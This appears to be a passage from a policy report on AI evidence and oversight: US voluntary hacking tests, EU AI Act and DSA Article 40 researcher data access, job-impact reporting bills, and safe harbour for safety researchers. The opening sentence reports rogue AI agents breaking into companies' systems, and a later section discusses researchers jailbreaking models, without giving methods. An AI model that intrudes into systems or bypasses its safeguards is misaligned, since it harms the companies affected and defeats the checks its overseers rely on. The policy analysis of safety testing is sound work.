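The United States has kept to the voluntary approach. In August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House hadn't released the framework, its measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Without the measures, outsiders can't judge how demanding the tests are.

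The US centre may also be losing its independence from politicians. By November, the Associated Press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) said that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

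There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But it negotiated the White House Accord with six AI companies, so it has a stake in showing that voluntary safety promises work. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether that stake affects its findings.

Congress could make the centre harder for a president to close by writing it into law. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Writing the centre into law wouldn't in itself give it a right to test models or a duty to publish.

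The European Union's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if these aren't enough, access to the models for its own tests. The Commission can fine companies that refuse.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because safety claims now rest on tests by the companies or by testers they select. If the body also assigned evaluators to companies, evaluators wouldn't have to worry about being invited back. The body would also need protection from political pressure, or it could end up in the same position as the US centre.

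### How researchers can demand data under Article 40

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines. Article 40 gives researchers a right to data from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. For information that is already public on a service, researchers apply directly to the company and don't need to belong to a university. For internal data, they have to go through a regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), guidance from the Irish media regulator, explains how this works:

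1. The researcher applies through an EU website, with a separate application for each platform. The regulator in the researcher's own country can give a first opinion, but the regulator where the company has its EU base decides. For most large platforms, that is Ireland.
2. The researcher has to meet seven conditions: belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding, be able to protect the data, show that the data are necessary, study a "systemic risk" or what the company does about it, and publish the results free of charge.
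3. The regulator has 80 working days to send the company a formal request or tell the researcher why it won't. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
5. The company provides the data by a date the regulator sets, either by sending them or by letting the researcher use them in a secure computer system.

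The rules cover far more data than Facebook gave its academic partners. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), researchers can ask for records of what individual users saw and for the results of a company's own experiments on new features. Commercial reasons don't automatically entitle a company to refuse, though they may justify stricter security. If the company and the regulator disagree, they can try mediation, but the regulator still decides.

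Companies must also provide the documents researchers need to understand the data, such as records of changes. Meta's academic partners could have used a right to these documents during the 2020 election studies.

The condition on commercial interests is stricter than most journals' rules. Coimisiún na Meán says researchers must be independent of such interests, and that disclosing them isn't enough. An academic with a large OpenAI grant might therefore struggle to get OpenAI's data. The guidance doesn't specify how large or how recent a grant must be to cause a problem.

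Researchers can't share the data with other researchers or with a journal's reviewers, and they have to apply again to use the same data in a second project. These rules protect users, but they also make mistakes harder to find, because a second team would have to make its own application to check a result.

### The first year of applications

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened. Their team wanted TikTok data to study how paid influencers and live streams had promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) wrote in *If at first you don’t succeed* that it did not meet five of the seven conditions.

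One almost trivial failure was that the team, from two Dutch universities, hadn't proved where its members worked, because the documents weren't in an official language of Ireland. More serious failures included not justifying the choice of data and not showing that the team could keep the data secure. Goanta and Iamnitchi had treated the application like a request for a research grant, but concluded that it was a legal procedure, for which researchers need their university's lawyers, data protection staff and security experts from the start. A small university or charity would find this difficult.

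By May 2026, researchers had made almost 50 requests for platform data and none had received any, a Commission official said (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). That month, the Commission and national regulators met the platforms to advance the first requests (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any, according to a summary of the talk (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*). No later approval is known.

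*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) said that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using its access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. But AlgorithmWatch itself described only making a request, so this was probably a misunderstanding.

So far, the voluntary route has been much faster, with Anthropic's pilot producing its first results in about six months. But Article 40 gives researchers the company doesn't know, or would prefer to avoid, the same right to apply as researchers it already works with. The first applications also faced untested rules and Irish regulators with a heavy load, because so many platforms are based in Ireland. Later applications should be quicker, though nobody can yet say by how much.

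### Does Article 40 cover AI chatbots?

At the end of 2026, Article 40 doesn't yet apply to any chatbot as a service in its own right, but it will soon apply to ChatGPT. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service under these rules. The rules already cover the AI answers in Google's search engine because they cover the search engine itself.

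It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT to search the web, but most conversations don't involve a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages, so it may also exclude ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They also see a legal argument for including these conversations, since OpenAI has to assess the risks of systems related to its search service.

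The answer will determine which studies are possible. Mental wellbeing is one of the systemic risks listed in the Act, so a researcher could propose to follow heavy users over several months, as OpenAI did in its study of emotional use. But people mostly confide in ordinary chat, where the researcher's rights are least certain. Elections are also on the list, and the search function would suit a study of how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. Article 40 probably won't help labour economists much, because the list doesn't include job losses.

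Even someone who applied in the first week of January would have to wait 80 working days, until late April, plus any time needed for changes OpenAI requested.

### Making companies report AI's effects on jobs

In November 2025, US senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled because of it. The department would publish the totals. The bill isn't known to have passed either chamber, and it will lapse in January unless Congress acts first. Since March 2025, New York State has required employers who file a notice of mass layoffs to say whether automation was a reason.

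Asking about empty positions makes sense, because the payroll evidence from France and the United States suggests that employers are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. But both measures require employers to judge the cause, and they may not know it. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 support staff leave during the year and it replaces only five. The manager may have left the other 15 positions empty because of a chatbot, weak sales or both. Employers also have reasons to give a misleading answer, since blaming AI may impress investors and blaming the economy may avoid a dispute with a union.

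A better law would have employers report things they can count, such as hires by occupation and age, and let researchers estimate the cause of any changes. It would also make developers report their business customers' use of AI, so that a statistical office could match it to employment records without persuading each customer to take part. No known US bill would place this duty on developers.

More than 200 economists and AI researchers had signed the open letter of July 2026 when it appeared. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that the letter calls on leaders to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI so that it complements people. The letter is only four sentences long, which helps explain why it attracted both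 company executives and academics who disagree about policy. But it doesn't ask for any particular law or say what legislators should measure.

### Protecting researchers who test without permission

Researchers who test a released model for dangerous behaviour often have to bypass its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Developers' terms of service usually forbid this, so researchers who do it may lose their accounts or even be sued. A safe harbour would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules.

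Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a review of seven leading developers, covering their policies, the access they gave researchers and how they enforced their terms. None gave outside testers comprehensive protection. Many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Some paid people who found security flaws, but few offered similar support for safety research.

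More than 350 researchers and advocates called for a safe harbour in an open letter in March 2024. They modelled it on computer security, where many companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly, and the US Justice Department has its own policy to protect them. The proposal for AI covers account suspensions as well as lawsuits, because researchers need an account to see what a chatbot writes, and a company can end a study by closing it.

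In October 2024, the US government refused to exempt this kind of research from a copyright law against bypassing digital locks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, was more helpful. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, and it mainly helps evaluators whom a company has accepted, not a graduate student with an ordinary account. No known US law protects researchers in that student's position.

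Companies reasonably worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. A safe harbour can require testers to use only their own accounts, report dangerous flaws privately and give the company time to fix them, so it would not protect someone who sold a working jailbreak.

### Privacy, secrets and slow laws

Compulsory access to chat records could harm users. People tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and marriages, and a researcher could misuse the records, as in the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Secure systems reduce the risk because researchers can analyse records without taking copies away. A regulator could also require a tool like Anthropic Insights, run by someone other than the developer. Neither approach is completely safe, as the successful attack on a copy of that tool showed, so some research questions won't justify the risk.

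Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse. A company can share its findings on users' loneliness without revealing how it trains its models. It may still claim that sharing them would expose trade secrets, and the regulator will need enough technical knowledge to dispute that. The law firm Matheson describes assessing such claims under Article 40 as inherently complex. It also notes that the Irish regulator can later end a researcher's access, which should make companies less worried about misuse.

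Security is harder because some findings are dangerous to make public. Governments can receive them in confidence, as they did when Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography. But intelligence agencies may want to use a flaw themselves rather than have it fixed, so telling a government doesn't always protect the public.

Laws also become outdated. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT launched, and nearly four years later the Commission had to classify the chatbot as a search engine. Lawmakers can put a general duty in the law and let a regulator update the details, but this can be slow, and the detailed rules for Article 40 took until October 2025. Laws are therefore better suited to lasting needs, such as access to usage data, than to specifying which test to run on a model next year.

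### When a demand for evidence becomes an excuse

Asking for more evidence can be a way to delay policy, so better evidence doesn't always lead to better policy. Tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to exaggerate doubts about whether smoking was harmful. Fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their internal reports predicted severe damage. An AI company could likewise respond to every study of job losses by saying that economists haven't proved the cause, while holding the usage data that would help them prove it.

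The demand can also be reasonable. The Stanford team's 19% employment gap for young workers may have causes other than AI, and a government that taxed automation because of that figure alone might do harm without any benefit. But waiting for certainty could leave a generation of graduates without help. One way to tell a sincere request from a delaying tactic is to ask the person making it what evidence would be enough and whether they will help collect it.

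Governments can likewise commit in advance to how they will respond to a result. For example, a government could promise to subsidise first jobs if the gap reached 30% and a second data source confirmed it. Economists who expect mass unemployment could accept that rule because they think the money will be spent, and those who expect none could accept it because they think it won't. The statistical office should calculate the figure, to avoid doubts like METR's about Anthropic's own warning threshold.
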